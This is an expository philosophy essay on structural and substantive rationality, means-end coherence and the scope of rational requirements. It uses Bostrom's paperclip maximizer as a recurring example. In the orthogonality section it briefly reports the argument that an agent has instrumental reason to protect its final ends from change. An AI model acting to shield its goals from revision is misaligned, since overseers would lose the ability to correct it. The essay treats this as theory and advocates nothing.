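# Structural and Substantive Rationality: Which One Constrains an Agent's Ends?

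## The two kinds of rationality and the question about ends

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of irrationality, structural and substantive. *Structural Rationality* (Kiesewetter and Worsnip, 2023), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of each. A woman is structurally irrational if she believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Her three beliefs cannot all be true, and she could work that out by reflection alone. The example of substantive irrationality is a man who stakes his life savings on a horse race. He may know the odds, want the excitement, and intend every step needed to place the bet, so that none of his attitudes conflict. Most people would still call him irrational, because he had strong reasons to keep his money.

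The difference matters a great deal for what an agent wants for its own sake. The cook's mistake is easy to identify, but it is harder to say what is irrational about a person or machine whose attitudes all fit together and who wants something pointless or terrible. Moral philosophers have long argued over whether either kind of rationality can exclude such an end, and writers on advanced AI have since taken up the question, often using the example of an imagined machine that wants only paperclips.

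An attitude, in this literature, is a mental state such as a belief, an intention or a preference. A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an attitude or an action, a formula that a review of *Being Realistic About Reasons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews credits to the book's author, T. M. Scanlon. Reasons differ from causes. In an example from an essay on Scanlon in The New York Review of Books, a driver's wish to avoid hitting a pedestrian explains why he turned the wheel, but he had a reason to turn it whether or not he did. A final end is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Structural rationality consists in having attitudes that cohere, which usually means only that they do not conflict; they need not support one another. Substantive rationality consists in responding correctly to the reasons one has.

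The words "one has" matter. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip (2021) compare two drinkers who mistake a glass of petrol for gin and tonic. One ordered the drink from a barman, and it looks and smells right. The other found the glass in a mechanic's garage, and it smells of petrol. The fact that the glass contains petrol counts against drinking in both cases, but only the man in the garage has evidence of it, and only he is irrational to drink. Fogal and Worsnip conclude that if substantive rationality is a matter of responding to reasons, those reasons are most plausibly the ones that the agent's evidence supports.

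They also describe Tom, who believes against all his evidence that he is Superman. Tom believes that Superman can fly but, having tried several times, that he cannot, so his beliefs are inconsistent. His brother Tim believes that he is Superman and that he can fly. Tim's beliefs are consistent, even though he holds two beliefs against the evidence and Tom holds only one. Tom could remove the inconsistency by coming to believe that he can fly, which would make him more coherent but give him another false belief.

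Another of Fogal and Worsnip's cases bears directly on ends. Talia intends to count the blades of grass in her garden, although counting gives her little pleasure, serves no other worthwhile purpose and takes time she could spend better. She knows that she must keep track of the number so far, but she can't be bothered to. Fogal and Worsnip find two separate faults here. Talia lacks sufficient reason to pursue the project, and she fails to intend the means to it. Suppose that she now buys a notebook and keeps a tally. This removes the incoherence, but she still lacks sufficient reason to count the grass, and checking whether her attitudes fit together would not reveal that.

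### Marks of a structural charge

Structural criticism typically concerns a combination of attitudes. A person who believes both a claim and its negation may have excellent evidence for one of the beliefs, but is at fault for holding both. The combination can also include the absence of an attitude, as when a student intends to pass his exams and believes that he must study to pass, but does not intend to study. Kiesewetter and Worsnip add two caveats. First, the philosopher John Broome suggests that a single belief in an outright contradiction is structurally irrational. Second, some combinations are faulty only in light of reasons. For example, it may be fine to intend to go to a job interview tomorrow, or to intend to wear swim shorts tomorrow, but foolish to intend both.

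A critic can identify structural irrationality without knowing which of a person's attitudes are justified or what their circumstances are. Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should give up, but they can agree that he should not hold both. Similarly, whether someone has good reason to go to medical school depends on her chances, the costs, and whether she would enjoy being a doctor. But if she intends to go, believes that she must take the entrance exam first, and does not intend to take it, she is irrational regardless of those facts.

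A critic can recognize incoherence even without knowing most of the content of an agent's attitudes. In *Rationality and Normativity*, Brunero describes someone who believes P, believes Q, and believes that if P then not Q, and remarks that the reader can already see the failure. Philosophers call a requirement content-neutral when it depends in this way on the pattern of an agent's attitudes and not on what they are about. The neutrality is a matter of degree, since logical relations among the contents still count. But it is still a problem for anyone who hopes that coherence will constrain ends, as two examples that Brunero takes from Kant show. A physician intends to heal his patient and a murderer intends to poison his victim, but each is distracted and does not intend to prepare the substance that he knows he must prepare. They share a structural fault, but only the murderer has an end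 he ought not to have, so a requirement that treats the two men alike cannot be what condemns that end.

### The cleaver and the name

The distinction is older than its current label. When Stephen Darwall published *Impartial Reason* in 1983, many philosophers believed that all of an agent's reasons depend on her desires or ends. Some argued for this view from the premise that it is irrational not to intend the means one believes necessary to one's ends. They reasoned that anyone who is irrational in this way must be failing to respond to a reason, and that only the end could have supplied that reason.

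Darwall's reply relies on a case that Kiesewetter and Worsnip adapt as follows. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible. She believes that the most violent way is with a cleaver, but she does not intend to use a cleaver. Jo's practical thinking has plainly gone wrong. According to the argument just given, she is ignoring a strong reason to use the cleaver, which she gave herself merely by deciding on the murder. Darwall rejects the inference from Jo's being irrational to her failing to respond to a reason. In his view, she violates a requirement of coherence, which he calls a principle of "relative rationality", and nothing follows about what she has reason to do. He says the same of the decision-theoretic rule to maximise utility given one's own preferences and probabilities.

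This keeps Jo from creating reasons for murder, but it also limits what her incoherence can show, because the charge of structural irrationality would no longer apply if she picked up the cleaver. An objection to the killing itself has to rest on the reasons against killing.

The name comes from Scanlon's *Structural Irrationality* (2007). Kiesewetter and Worsnip know of no earlier use of the term in its current sense, though Nida-Rümelin used it in 2001 for something somewhat different.

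### Whether both deserve the word "rationality"

Some philosophers accept that there are reasons and that people ought to respond to them, but use the word "rational" only for coherence. Scanlon did so in 1998. In a passage quoted in *What Apparent Reasons Appear to Be*, he reserved the "clearest sense" of irrationality for people who take something to be a reason and yet are not influenced by it as they should be. On this usage, a person who never sees the reason makes a different kind of mistake.

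Broome agrees, arguing that whether a person is rational depends only on her mind, while her reasons can change without any change in her mind. In his example, the fish in front of Lois contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she has no idea of the danger, so she is not irrational if she eats it. Defenders of substantive rationality can agree about Lois, because they think rationality requires responding to the reasons her evidence makes available, and she has no evidence of salmonella. The man drinking petrol in the garage is a harder case for Broome. He does exactly what he believes he has reason to do and shows no other incoherence, so he is not irrational on Broome's theory.

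Broome also appeals to ordinary English, in which he says the substantive sense does not exist. He calls it "an invention of philosophers". Fogal and Worsnip point out that he uses this sense himself in the same passage, when he stipulates that a certain false belief is not irrational because good evidence supports it. This seems a fair objection, at least for beliefs, and most epistemologists already take it for granted that ignoring one's evidence is irrational.

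Usage is less settled when it comes to ends. In a review of Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together*, Way (2022) notes that Worsnip counts immorality as a type of substantive irrationality while admitting that people ordinarily hesitate to call it irrational. Way also asks what makes coherence and responsiveness to reasons two forms of one thing if neither reduces to the other, and wonders whether Worsnip would call the matter terminological. For the question about ends, the matter is largely terminological. A follower of Broome will say that a coherent agent with a worthless end is not irrational, but can still say that it ought not to have that end. The remaining disagreement is about whether there are reasons against having such an end, and we can't settle that by deciding whether to call the agent irrational.

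Ralph Wedgwood goes further and denies that there are two kinds of rationality to distinguish. If an agent's evidence lies in her own mind, he argues, then believing against the evidence is itself a clash between mental states, and so a kind of incoherence. Fogal and Worsnip answer with the example of someone who, in August 2020, was 95 per cent confident that Biden would be the next president, though her evidence did not warrant that much confidence. She may have misjudged how much the evidence showed, but calling that incoherent stretches the word. Someone who used the word as broadly as Wedgwood does could say that coherence excludes worthless ends, but only because they had already counted responsiveness to reasons as part of coherence.

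According to another review of *Fitting Things Together*, decision theorists and formal epistemologists have argued over whether rationality requires particular rules without being very clear about which kind of rationality they mean.

### The paperclip maximizer

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) asks readers to imagine artificial minds whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to calculate decimal places of pi, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximizer, a highly capable agent whose only final end is that there be as many paperclips as possible, has become the stock example. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, with few exceptions, an agent could in principle have any final end, or "final goal" as he calls it, however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

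He uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He avoids the word "rationality" in the thesis itself because some philosophers use it for a "normatively thicker" concept. He takes no position on whether a given preference is irrational, as long as the reader grants that it need not be unintelligent.

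Instrumental rationality in Bostrom's sense includes elements of both kinds. Intending the means to one's ends belongs to structural rationality, while predicting well requires believing what the evidence supports, which is substantive rationality about belief. Tim with his cape is merely consistent, but the paperclip maximizer also responds to reasons for belief, and does so better than any human being. In this respect it resembles Talia with her notebook, with vastly more skill. This leaves open whether it also has reasons that bear on its end, and whether a mind so good with evidence would respond to them.

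### Four senses of ruling out an end

A claim that rationality "rules out" the maximizer's end, or any other, can mean at least four things. The sorting is this reference's own.

It can mean that no agent could have the end. Bostrom allows for a few weak constraints of this kind. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motivations, and motivations may have to connect with a system's decision-making to count as its own. The goal of making paperclips easily meets these constraints. Bostrom expects that a machine with such a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

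Someone who grants that an agent could have the end may still say that having it would be irrational, whatever else the agent wants or believes. The complaint about Talia's counting is close to this claim, though Fogal and Worsnip exempt her if she has met highly misleading evidence that counting grass is worthwhile. The claim seems to require a reason against the end that does not depend on what the agent wants, and philosophers disagree about whether any such reasons exist. An end with contradictory content might be an exception. If Broome is right that a single contradictory belief is incoherent, perhaps a single contradictory end is too, and it could then be irrational even without such a reason.

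A much weaker claim is that the end is irrational only in combination with certain other attitudes. Jo's end conflicts with her not intending to use the cleaver. A machine that believed it ought to stop making paperclips, but did not intend to stop, would have a similar conflict. Either agent could resolve the conflict by giving up the end. But if the requirement forbids only the combination, either could instead change one of the other attitudes and keep the end.

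Finally, the claim may be a prediction that a capable reasoner would be unlikely to keep the end. Bostrom offers considerations on both sides. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final ends if it still has them later, which gives it an instrumental reason to protect them from change. But it might adopt a new final end, such as honouring its commitments, so that others will trust it. An intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may also lose its intelligence before it loses that desire.

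The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible in principle, and Bostrom adds that it does not imply that an arbitrary goal would be easy to install. Even if a philosopher proved that wanting only paperclips is irrational whatever else one wants, the thesis would stand, and so would Bostrom's warning that a system can fail such normative tests and still be very powerful. Conversely, the fact that an agent drops something it valued does not show that there was anything wrong with valuing it. Bostrom describes an agent that discards part of its utility function, the assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents its preferences, because storing that part takes too many resources given how seldom it would make a difference.

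## Means-end coherence and the scope of its requirement

Jo with her cleaver and the physician who neglects to prepare the medicine both violate the requirement to intend the means they believe necessary to their ends. In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Way describes a fairgoer who intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes that she must stand in line to do so, but does not intend to stand in line. The requirement seems to hold whatever reasons she has for her end, although Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that it could not exist without further principles about which ends to adopt.

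Following Broome, Way limits the requirement to steps that the agent believes it will not take unless it intends to. The visitor will have to breathe while she rides, but she need not intend to breathe.

Philosophers disagree about how to state the requirement of means-end coherence. The disagreement matters for ends because only one of the two formulations allows an incoherent agent to comply by giving up its end.

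### Two forms of the requirement

Let E stand for intending the end, B for believing the means necessary, and M for intending the means. R means "rationality requires", and the arrow means "if ... then", read so that a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. The narrow-scope form is:

(E and B) → R(M)

If the agent intends the end and believes the means necessary, then rationality requires it to intend the means. The wide-scope form is:

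R((E and B) → M)

In its wide-scope form, means-end coherence is the requirement that, if an agent intends an end and believes a means necessary to it, the agent intends the means. Here "rationality requires" governs the whole conditional. In the narrow-scope form it governs only the last part, so if the agent intends the end and believes the means necessary, rationality requires it to intend the means.

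Suppose the paperclip maximizer intends to make as many paperclips as it can and believes that it must acquire wire to do so, but does not intend to acquire any. It can respond in several ways.

| What the machine does | Narrow form | Wide form |
|---|---|---|
| Forms the intention to acquire wire | Complies | Complies |
| Gives up its end | The requirement no longer applies | Complies |
| Stops believing that it needs wire | The requirement no longer applies | Complies |
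| Changes nothing | Violates | Violates |

An agent violates both forms when E and B are true and M is false, and neither otherwise. Fink's *The Property of Rationality* reports a similar general claim by Broome, that whether an agent is fully rational does not depend on whether we give such requirements wide or narrow scope. A maximizer that already intends to acquire the wire therefore violates neither form. Scope does affect what an incoherent agent has to do and what else follows from the requirement.

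Some critics say that the wide form misreads ordinary sentences such as "If you intend to ride, you ought to stand in line". Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, point out that its defenders can avoid the conditional by writing the requirement as a ban on a combination, R(not (E and B and not M)). The requirement then doesn't depend on what "if" means.

### Detachment and bootstrapping

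The narrow form, together with the fact that the machine has the end and the belief, implies that rationality requires the machine to intend to acquire wire. Philosophers call this inference detachment. The wide form allows it only with a further principle: if p is true, and rationality requires that if p then q, then rationality requires that q.

Most philosophers reject that principle, and a short derivation shows one reason why. "If the machine has the end and the belief, it intends to acquire wire" is logically equivalent to "If the machine does not intend to acquire wire, it lacks the end or the belief". Suppose that R treats equivalent conditionals alike. The principle then yields a requirement to intend to acquire wire from the first conditional and a requirement to lose the end or the belief from the second. The machine would have to do both, although either alone would make it coherent.

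Detachment is most troubling when the end or the means is terrible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, a supplement by Niko Kolodny and John Brunero, describes someone who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow form, rationality requires him to intend the killing. If people also ought to do what rationality requires, which is a separate question, then he ought to intend it. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping because the ruler, like Jo, appears to create a reason or an obligation merely by adopting an attitude.

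Way argues that we can't explain the ruler's incoherence by weakening the conclusion to say that he has only some reason to intend the killing. People often have some reason to do something and properly don't do it, whereas there is definitely something wrong with intending an end but not the means.

Another response is to derive the reasons for a means from the reasons for the end, ignoring the agent's intention. The ruler would then have no reason to kill unless he had a reason to stay in power. White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, argues that such theories go wrong when an agent has several permissible options. For example, someone might have equally good reasons to spend the day at a museum or at a concert, and choose the museum. Her reasons for going to the concert are still just as good, so the reasons for the ends cannot explain why she must now buy a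 museum ticket and not a concert ticket.

The wide form avoids these difficulties. It implies that the ruler should give up his ambition, revise his belief, or intend the killing, but not that he should intend the killing in particular. It also explains what is wrong with him while he does none of these. Broome, R. Jay Wallace, Jonathan Dancy and Darwall have all defended versions of it.

Defenders of the wide form do not need to assume that people ought to be rational. Way, in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, considers someone who intends to do something obviously crazy. It is implausible that rationality requires her to intend the means, since that intention would itself be irrational. And if she abandons the plan, she does not seem to have failed to do anything rationality required of her. A defender of the narrow form can answer that the requirement lapses when she abandons the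 plan. But the narrow form still implies that rationality requires her to intend the means for as long as she has the plan.

Kant can be read as supporting either position. On the standard reading, his hypothetical imperatives bind everyone either to take the means to an end or not to have that end. Schroeder (2005) argues in *The Hypothetical Imperative?* that Kant thought they bind only people who have the end.

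### Symmetry

The wide form is symmetric because it counts every way of escaping the forbidden combination as compliance. Mark Schroeder objects that some ways are plainly better than others. His main example is the enkratic requirement, which forbids believing that one ought to do something while failing to intend it. A person can satisfy the wide version by acting on her conscience, or by deciding that she has no such obligation because she isn't going to fulfil it anyway. Schroeder calls the second response rationalization, and objects that the wide form treats it as just as good as the first.

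The same objection applies to means and ends. Suppose the maximizer notices it is not going to acquire wire, and for that reason stops believing that paperclips require wire. It now satisfies the wide form, but it has reasoned very badly. Way thinks it is also typically unreasonable to give up an end because one is not going to take the means, and calls this irresolute.

The case of the end seems less clear to me than the case of the belief. A prediction about what one will do isn't evidence about what paperclips are made of, but it can bear on whether a plan is worth keeping.

 

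Kiesewetter, drawing on Michael Bratman, argues that an agent who keeps an intention she will not carry out is liable to waste resources. A visitor who knows she will never stand in line for a ride therefore has some reason to stop planning around it.

Way replies to Schroeder that complying with the wide form is not enough to be rational. An agent must also hold and revise its attitudes on a suitable basis, and separate principles govern that. Philosophers need such principles anyway. Someone who believes what her evidence supports, but does so out of wishful thinking, is not rational in believing it, even though the belief is a rational one to have. The maximizer that talks itself out of its belief about wire makes a mistake of this kind. It no longer violates the means-end requirement, but it has dropped a belief on a bad basis.

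Schroeder anticipates a reply like this and argues that it brings back the narrow form. If another principle forbids an agent to drop the belief, forming the intention may be the only way left to satisfy every requirement. Way answers that his principles forbid dropping the belief only on a bad basis, so an agent that drops it on a good basis can satisfy every requirement without forming the intention. He adds that these principles could not replace the wide form, because an agent can fail to intend the means without holding any attitude on a bad basis, and something has still gone wrong.

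Way's own formulation also removes the option of escaping through the belief:

B → R(E → M)

If the machine believes that it needs wire to make paperclips, rationality requires it either to intend to acquire wire or not to intend to make paperclips. It can therefore comply by giving up its end. If it loses the belief instead, it does not comply, because the requirement no longer applies to it.

In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Kolodny objects that rationality can require an agent to resolve a conflict in one of two ways only if the agent could reason to either resolution from the conflicting states themselves. The maximizer can reason from its end and its belief to an intention to acquire wire. To resolve the conflict the other way, it would have to reason from not intending to acquire wire. But reasoning starts from attitudes, and not intending is only the lack of one. The wide form therefore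 fails Kolodny's test.

Way rejects the test as too demanding because it implies that an agent must be able to rationally drop each attitude in a forbidden combination, even a belief that amounts to knowledge. If the machine knows that paperclips require wire, it may have no rational way to lose that belief, but its incoherence is no less a fault. Brunero and Broome likewise separate the question of which combinations are irrational from that of which attitudes may be based on which, while Kolodny thinks the requirements themselves must settle both. Way's reply seems sufficient to defend the wide-scope requirement, but it relies heavily on principles about basing, and he does not commit to a particular account of them.

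### States, processes and time

A state requirement forbids an agent to hold a certain combination of attitudes, while a process requirement governs how the agent forms, keeps or drops attitudes. Kolodny illustrates the difference with a bolt of lightning that knocks out one of a person's two inconsistent beliefs, leaving her in a coherent state that she did not reach rationally. He argues that only process requirements can guide an agent, since a ban on a state does not specify what to do next. If the wide means-end requirement were a process requirement of the kind he describes, an incoherent maximizer would have to form the intention to acquire wire because of its end and belief, or give up one of those because it lacked the intention. Kolodny thinks that nobody can reason from the lack of an intention to giving up an end or belief. Way proposes a looser requirement to make one of the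 changes on any basis, with the basing principles determining which bases are acceptable.

Even requirements on states face a difficulty about time, because agents need time to adjust their attitudes. One might therefore say that an agent with the end and the belief at noon must intend the means by one o'clock. In its wide form, this requires the maximizer either to lack the end or the belief at noon, or to intend at one o'clock to acquire wire. If it had both at noon, it cannot change that later, so it can comply only by having the intention. The requirement to intend the means then seems to detach after all. Kiesewetter and Worsnip regard it as unsettled whether a wide requirement can extend over time and remain symmetric, and they cite Errol Lord's 2014 work in that debate. A wide-scoper can avoid the difficulty by requiring coherence at each moment, but must then call an agent irrational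 while it is still adjusting its attitudes.

### Ends that an agent cannot give up

The wide form is appealing largely because an agent can satisfy it by dropping the end. Kieran Setiya, drawing on work by Patricia Greenspan, asks what happens when the agent cannot do so. Suppose the maximizer's builders have fixed its end permanently, and it cannot lose its belief about wire either.

1. The machine ought to give up its end, or give up its belief, or intend to acquire wire.
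2. It cannot give up its end or its belief, so intending to acquire wire is a necessary means to doing what it ought to do.
3. If an agent ought to do something, it ought to take the necessary means.
4. Therefore the machine ought to intend to acquire wire.

If the ruler cannot give up his ambition or his belief, the same steps show that he ought to intend to kill his rival. This conclusion made the narrow form look unacceptable.

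Broome rejects the third step. In his counterexample, you ought to see the doctor, and to do so you must take the day off work. But if you took the day off, you would sit at home watching television. So you ought not to take the day off, even though it is necessary for something you ought to do. Way doubts that this answers Setiya's argument. Taking the day off is necessary but not sufficient for seeing the doctor, whereas the machine's intending to acquire wire would be both necessary and sufficient for compliance. Setiya could restrict the principle to means that are both.

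The general principle remains in dispute. Kiesewetter has defended it against counterexamples like Broome's, but White (2016), in *Transmission Failures*, argues that the defence relies on assumptions that are too strong. Way suggests that such principles, however convincing for actions, may not extend to reasons for attitudes.

Broome can also question the first step, which says that the machine *ought* to be coherent. In later work he holds that rationality requires coherence, but leaves open whether anyone has a reason to do what rationality requires. Setiya's argument does not apply to that claim unless a further premise connects rationality with what an agent ought to do.

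Bratman thinks that agents have a reason to be coherent because they have a reason to govern themselves. An agent that cannot revise an end cannot govern itself in that area, so it lacks this reason for coherence and has no such reason to transfer to the means. Bratman accepts that the rational requirement still applies, which means that an agent can be irrational without having any reason to change. Brunero further objects that someone who does not know that he cannot change his end may deliberate carefully and decide to take the means. He seems to be governing himself, so on Bratman's view he would have a reason to be coherent, and Setiya's argument would apply to him again.

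Joseph Raz has an argument that does not require a fixed end. He holds that an agent with a reason to do something has a reason to do whatever would bring it about, even if other things would also bring it about. Any of three changes would make the incoherent maximizer coherent, so if it has a reason to be coherent, it has a reason to make each of them. It would have a reason to acquire the intention, but also a reason to give up its end.

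This argument that coherence can count against an end depends on a doubtful principle. Broome replies that someone with a reason to relieve his hunger could do so by eating a sandwich or by killing himself, and it is hard to believe that his hunger gives him a reason to kill himself. Even if Raz is right, the distracted physician acquires the same reason to stop trying to heal his patient, so the argument does not distinguish good ends from bad ones.

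### What scope settles about ends

The narrow form takes the agent's end as given and requires the means. The wide form permits the agent to abandon the end, but does not by itself demand it. Reversing Setiya's case produces one in which abandoning the end is the only way to comply. A paperclip maximizer cannot bring itself to intend to acquire wire and cannot stop believing that it needs some. If it ought to be coherent, and ought to take the necessary means to coherence, then it ought to give up making paperclips. But by the same argument, a physician who could not bring himself to prepare the medicine would have to give up healing his patient. In both cases the demand depends on what the agent is unable to do, not on whether the end is worth pursuing.

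Permission to give up an end is also not a reason to give it up. Way considers an account of basing on which a belief is a proper basis for dropping an attitude only if its content, if true, would be a reason against that attitude. To abandon its end in this way, the maximizer must believe something that would count against making paperclips, and the means-end requirement does not supply that belief. A maximizer that intends to acquire all the wire it thinks it needs already satisfies both forms of the requirement and can go on making paperclips.

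## Whether there is a reason to be coherent

Setiya's argument about fixed ends and Raz's argument about the ways of becoming coherent both assume that an agent ought to be coherent, or at least has a reason to be. Kolodny questioned this assumption in *Why Be Rational?* His challenge concerns structural rationality in particular, because it is fair to ask for a reason to be coherent, whereas nobody needs a further reason to respond to her reasons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Anyone who, like Darwall, denies that Jo's incoherence is a failure to respond to a reason has to explain why Jo should care about being coherent.

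Brunero imagines a man who admits that he is irrational and answers "So what?" The rules of fashion forbid wearing socks with sandals, and Catholicism requires attending Mass on Sundays, but someone who breaks both rules may see no reason to care. The man wants to know why rationality is different. A modest answer is that there is always some reason to be coherent, though other reasons may outweigh it. A more ambitious answer is that this reason is always decisive, so people always ought to be coherent. Brunero thinks everyday criticism assumes the ambitious view, since someone who points out the contradictions in a friend's theology seems to mean that the friend is not as he ought to be.

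Even the modest answer is hard to defend, because becoming coherent can make a person worse off. Suppose a man believes he ought to exercise now but does not intend to, and his doctor has wisely forbidden it. If he forms the intention, he satisfies the enkratic requirement and harms himself. He would do better to drop the belief, but the doctor's advice already gave him a reason to do that.

### Deriving the reason from something else

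One way to answer the man is to show that coherence serves something else he has reason to want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several proposals. Bratman holds that coherence helps people govern themselves, Wedgwood that it helps them do what is objectively choiceworthy, and Carl Mildenberger that it makes them interpretable to others. Korsgaard connects it with being an agent at all. Each proposal works only if coherence always serves the good in question and everyone always has a reason to pursue that good. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has yet shown that any of the proposals meets both conditions.

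Bratman's reason to be coherent lapses when an agent cannot revise an end. It also depends on people always having a reason to govern themselves, but someone might sensibly leave a decision to others.

Wedgwood's proposal avoids that second doubt, because people surely have reason to do what is choiceworthy. The difficulty is that becoming more coherent can make a person's intentions less choiceworthy, as it does for the man who takes up exercise against his doctor's orders. Perhaps coherence generally makes intentions more choiceworthy, but that would not give people a reason to be coherent in every case.

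Both doubts apply to Mildenberger's proposal. We have little trouble interpreting Tom, whose beliefs about Superman conflict, and a hermit may not care whether anyone can interpret him.

### A reason that rests on nothing else

In *Vindicating the Normativity of Rationality*, Southwood (2008) thinks it is a mistake to look for such a derivation. He compares the challenge to the question "Why be moral?", which H. A. Prichard rejected in 1912 because he thought nothing outside morality could justify being moral. In Southwood's view, our failure to find an independent justification for obeying rational requirements should not shake our belief that they matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts him among those who hold that when rationality prohibits a combination of attitudes, that fact is itself a reason to avoid it. He does accept that philosophers should explain what makes rational requirements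 normative by nature, and he finds three existing explanations inadequate.

Kolodny objects that it would be fetishistic to pursue coherence for its own sake. Brunero calls the aim of such a pursuit "psychic tidiness" and notes that lists of things good in themselves usually include friendship, pleasure and justice, but very rarely coherence. He also doubts the analogy with Prichard, who relied on the claim that moral duties are self-evident. When two beliefs conflict, at least one is false, which is a good reason to look at the evidence again. It is much less evident that the conflict itself provides an additional reason.

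Kolodny has a more general objection. People normally decide what to believe by considering the evidence, without asking whether the belief would fit with their others. A reason to believe something for the sake of coherence looks rather like a bribe to believe it, since neither bears on whether the belief is true. Philosophers call these "reasons of the wrong kind". Many deny that they are reasons at all, and even those who accept them typically think they make no difference to whether an attitude is rational.

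### Why coherence might only seem binding

Kolodny concludes that there is no general reason to be coherent, and tries to explain why there seems to be one. On his transparency account, rationality requires a person to have an attitude when she believes she has conclusive reason to have it. The man who believes he ought to exercise will therefore feel that he must intend to, because he feels the force of a reason he mistakenly thinks he has.

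This account explains how things seem to the man better than how they seem to other people. His doctor can criticise him as irrational without sharing his belief about exercise, and his having that belief does not explain why her remark is a criticism. Bridges (2009), in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency*, argues that Kolodny has not explained the appearance of normativity. The account also fits some incoherent combinations of attitudes poorly. A paperclip maximizer could intend to make paperclips, believe that it needs wire and not intend to acquire any, without having any beliefs about reasons.

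Other philosophers, including Derek Parfit and Mark Schroeder, appeal to apparent reasons, which they usually understand as the reasons a person would have if her beliefs were true. The drinker who mistakes petrol for gin has an apparent reason to drink it. In *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, Way asks whether rationality is normative in the way that morality and prudence are but etiquette is not. He thinks the apparent-reasons account supports a positive answer, because someone who denied that there are any reasons would also have to deny that the drinker would have a reason to drink if the glass contained gin. Kiesewetter replies that this makes rationality normative only in a technical sense, because the drinker's mistake gives him no actual reason to drink petrol.

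It is also unclear how apparent reasons explain means-end coherence. Even if everything the maximizer believes about wire is true, it does not follow that it has a reason to acquire wire, unless it has a reason to make paperclips. Way suggests instead that believing a means is necessary gives a person a belief-relative reason not to intend the end without intending the means, and she can respond to that reason by giving up the end. Coherence between degrees of confidence is harder to explain. Someone who is 61 per cent confident that it will rain and 40 per cent confident that it won't is incoherent, because the figures should add up to 100, but it is hard to say which of her beliefs, if true, would give her a conclusive reason to change either figure.

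Anyone who gives up on finding a reason to be coherent must also explain what a requirement of rationality is. Requirements of fashion exist because of social conventions, but nobody supposes that requirements of rationality do. Kiesewetter, according to a review of his 2017 book *The Normativity of Rationality*, finds it unclear what philosophers mean by rational requirements that people may have no reason to obey.

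### Worsnip's account

Worsnip defends dualism, the view that structural and substantive rationality are both genuine kinds of rationality and neither reduces to the other. He begins his account of incoherence by observing that incoherent people are hard to make sense of. In one example, Val intends to get a certificate this year and believes that she must attend Monday's training to get it, but does not intend to attend. We naturally suppose that she has forgotten something or has not put these things together. If she were fully aware of all three facts and felt no inclination to change anything, we would say that she merely wished for the certificate.

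Worsnip turns this observation into a test. A set of attitudes is incoherent if and only if it is part of the nature of at least some of those attitudes that anyone who holds the whole set is disposed to revise at least one of them under "full transparency". A person meets this condition when she knows and consciously believes that she has all the attitudes, with no self-deception or fragmentation. The set can also include the lack of an attitude. In *What is (In)coherence?*, Worsnip presented this as an account of what incoherence is, but in *Fitting Things Together* he claims only that it identifies the incoherent sets. People can still be incoherent on this test, because they are often not fully aware of their attitudes and even strong dispositions sometimes fail.

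Some cases are awkward for this test. People seem able to act knowingly against their own judgment. Worsnip suggests that such akrasia is incoherent to a lesser degree, but he is reluctantly prepared to conclude that it is not structurally irrational. Way raises the case of someone who believes P, believes that if P then Q, and has no belief about Q. If she brought these beliefs to mind, she would surely tend to believe Q, so she seems to be incoherent by this test. Yet many philosophers deny that people must believe all the consequences of their beliefs.

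The paperclip maximizer passes the test. Suppose it wants only paperclips, believes that it needs wire, intends to acquire some, and is fully aware of all three attitudes. Nothing in the nature of those attitudes would dispose it to revise any of them.

Worsnip answers Kolodny by looking at how people deliberate. Someone considering a conference in Auckland, for which she would have to fly, chooses between going and flying together and doing neither, rather than deciding first whether to go and then whether to fly. Worsnip thinks she is responding to the incoherence of intending to go without intending to fly, which gives her a reason to treat that combination as off-limits. This is a reason to deliberate in a certain way, not a reason for any particular attitude, so it need not come up when she weighs the merits of the trip, which is where Kolodny found no role for coherence. Worsnip adds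 that the reason is basic and of the right kind, because it is fitting to exclude incoherent combinations whether or not doing so has any value.

Kiesewetter, in *Review of Fitting Things Together*, compares the claim that we have a basic reason to be coherent with the claim that we have a basic reason to avoid ungrammatical sentences. We often have reason to speak grammatically because we want people to understand us, but hardly anyone thinks the rules of grammar are reasons in themselves. Kiesewetter sees no better ground for thinking so about coherence.

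Kiesewetter also questions Worsnip's appeal to what is fitting. If "fitting" means correct by the standards of an activity, there may be no reason to do what is fitting. A move may be correct in a game, but a player who could save a life by making an incorrect move has no competing reason to make the correct one. If instead an act is fitting only when there is a reason to do it, Worsnip cannot say that excluding incoherent combinations is fitting without assuming the reason he is trying to establish. Kiesewetter's objection leaves open that there is such a reason, but Worsnip needs another argument for it.

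Way offers a simpler explanation of the Auckland case. The traveller does not consider going without flying because it is impossible, which is reason enough not to consider it. Way is unsure how far this explanation generalises. He also describes a view close to Worsnip's, on which the incoherence of a combination of attitudes is itself a reason against having it. On that view, being rational would always consist in responding to reasons, some of which would be reasons of coherence. This would neatly explain why both kinds of rationality count as rationality, but a defender would still have to persuade those who, like Kolodny, doubt that there are such reasons.

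### Incoherence as a guarantee of some other failure

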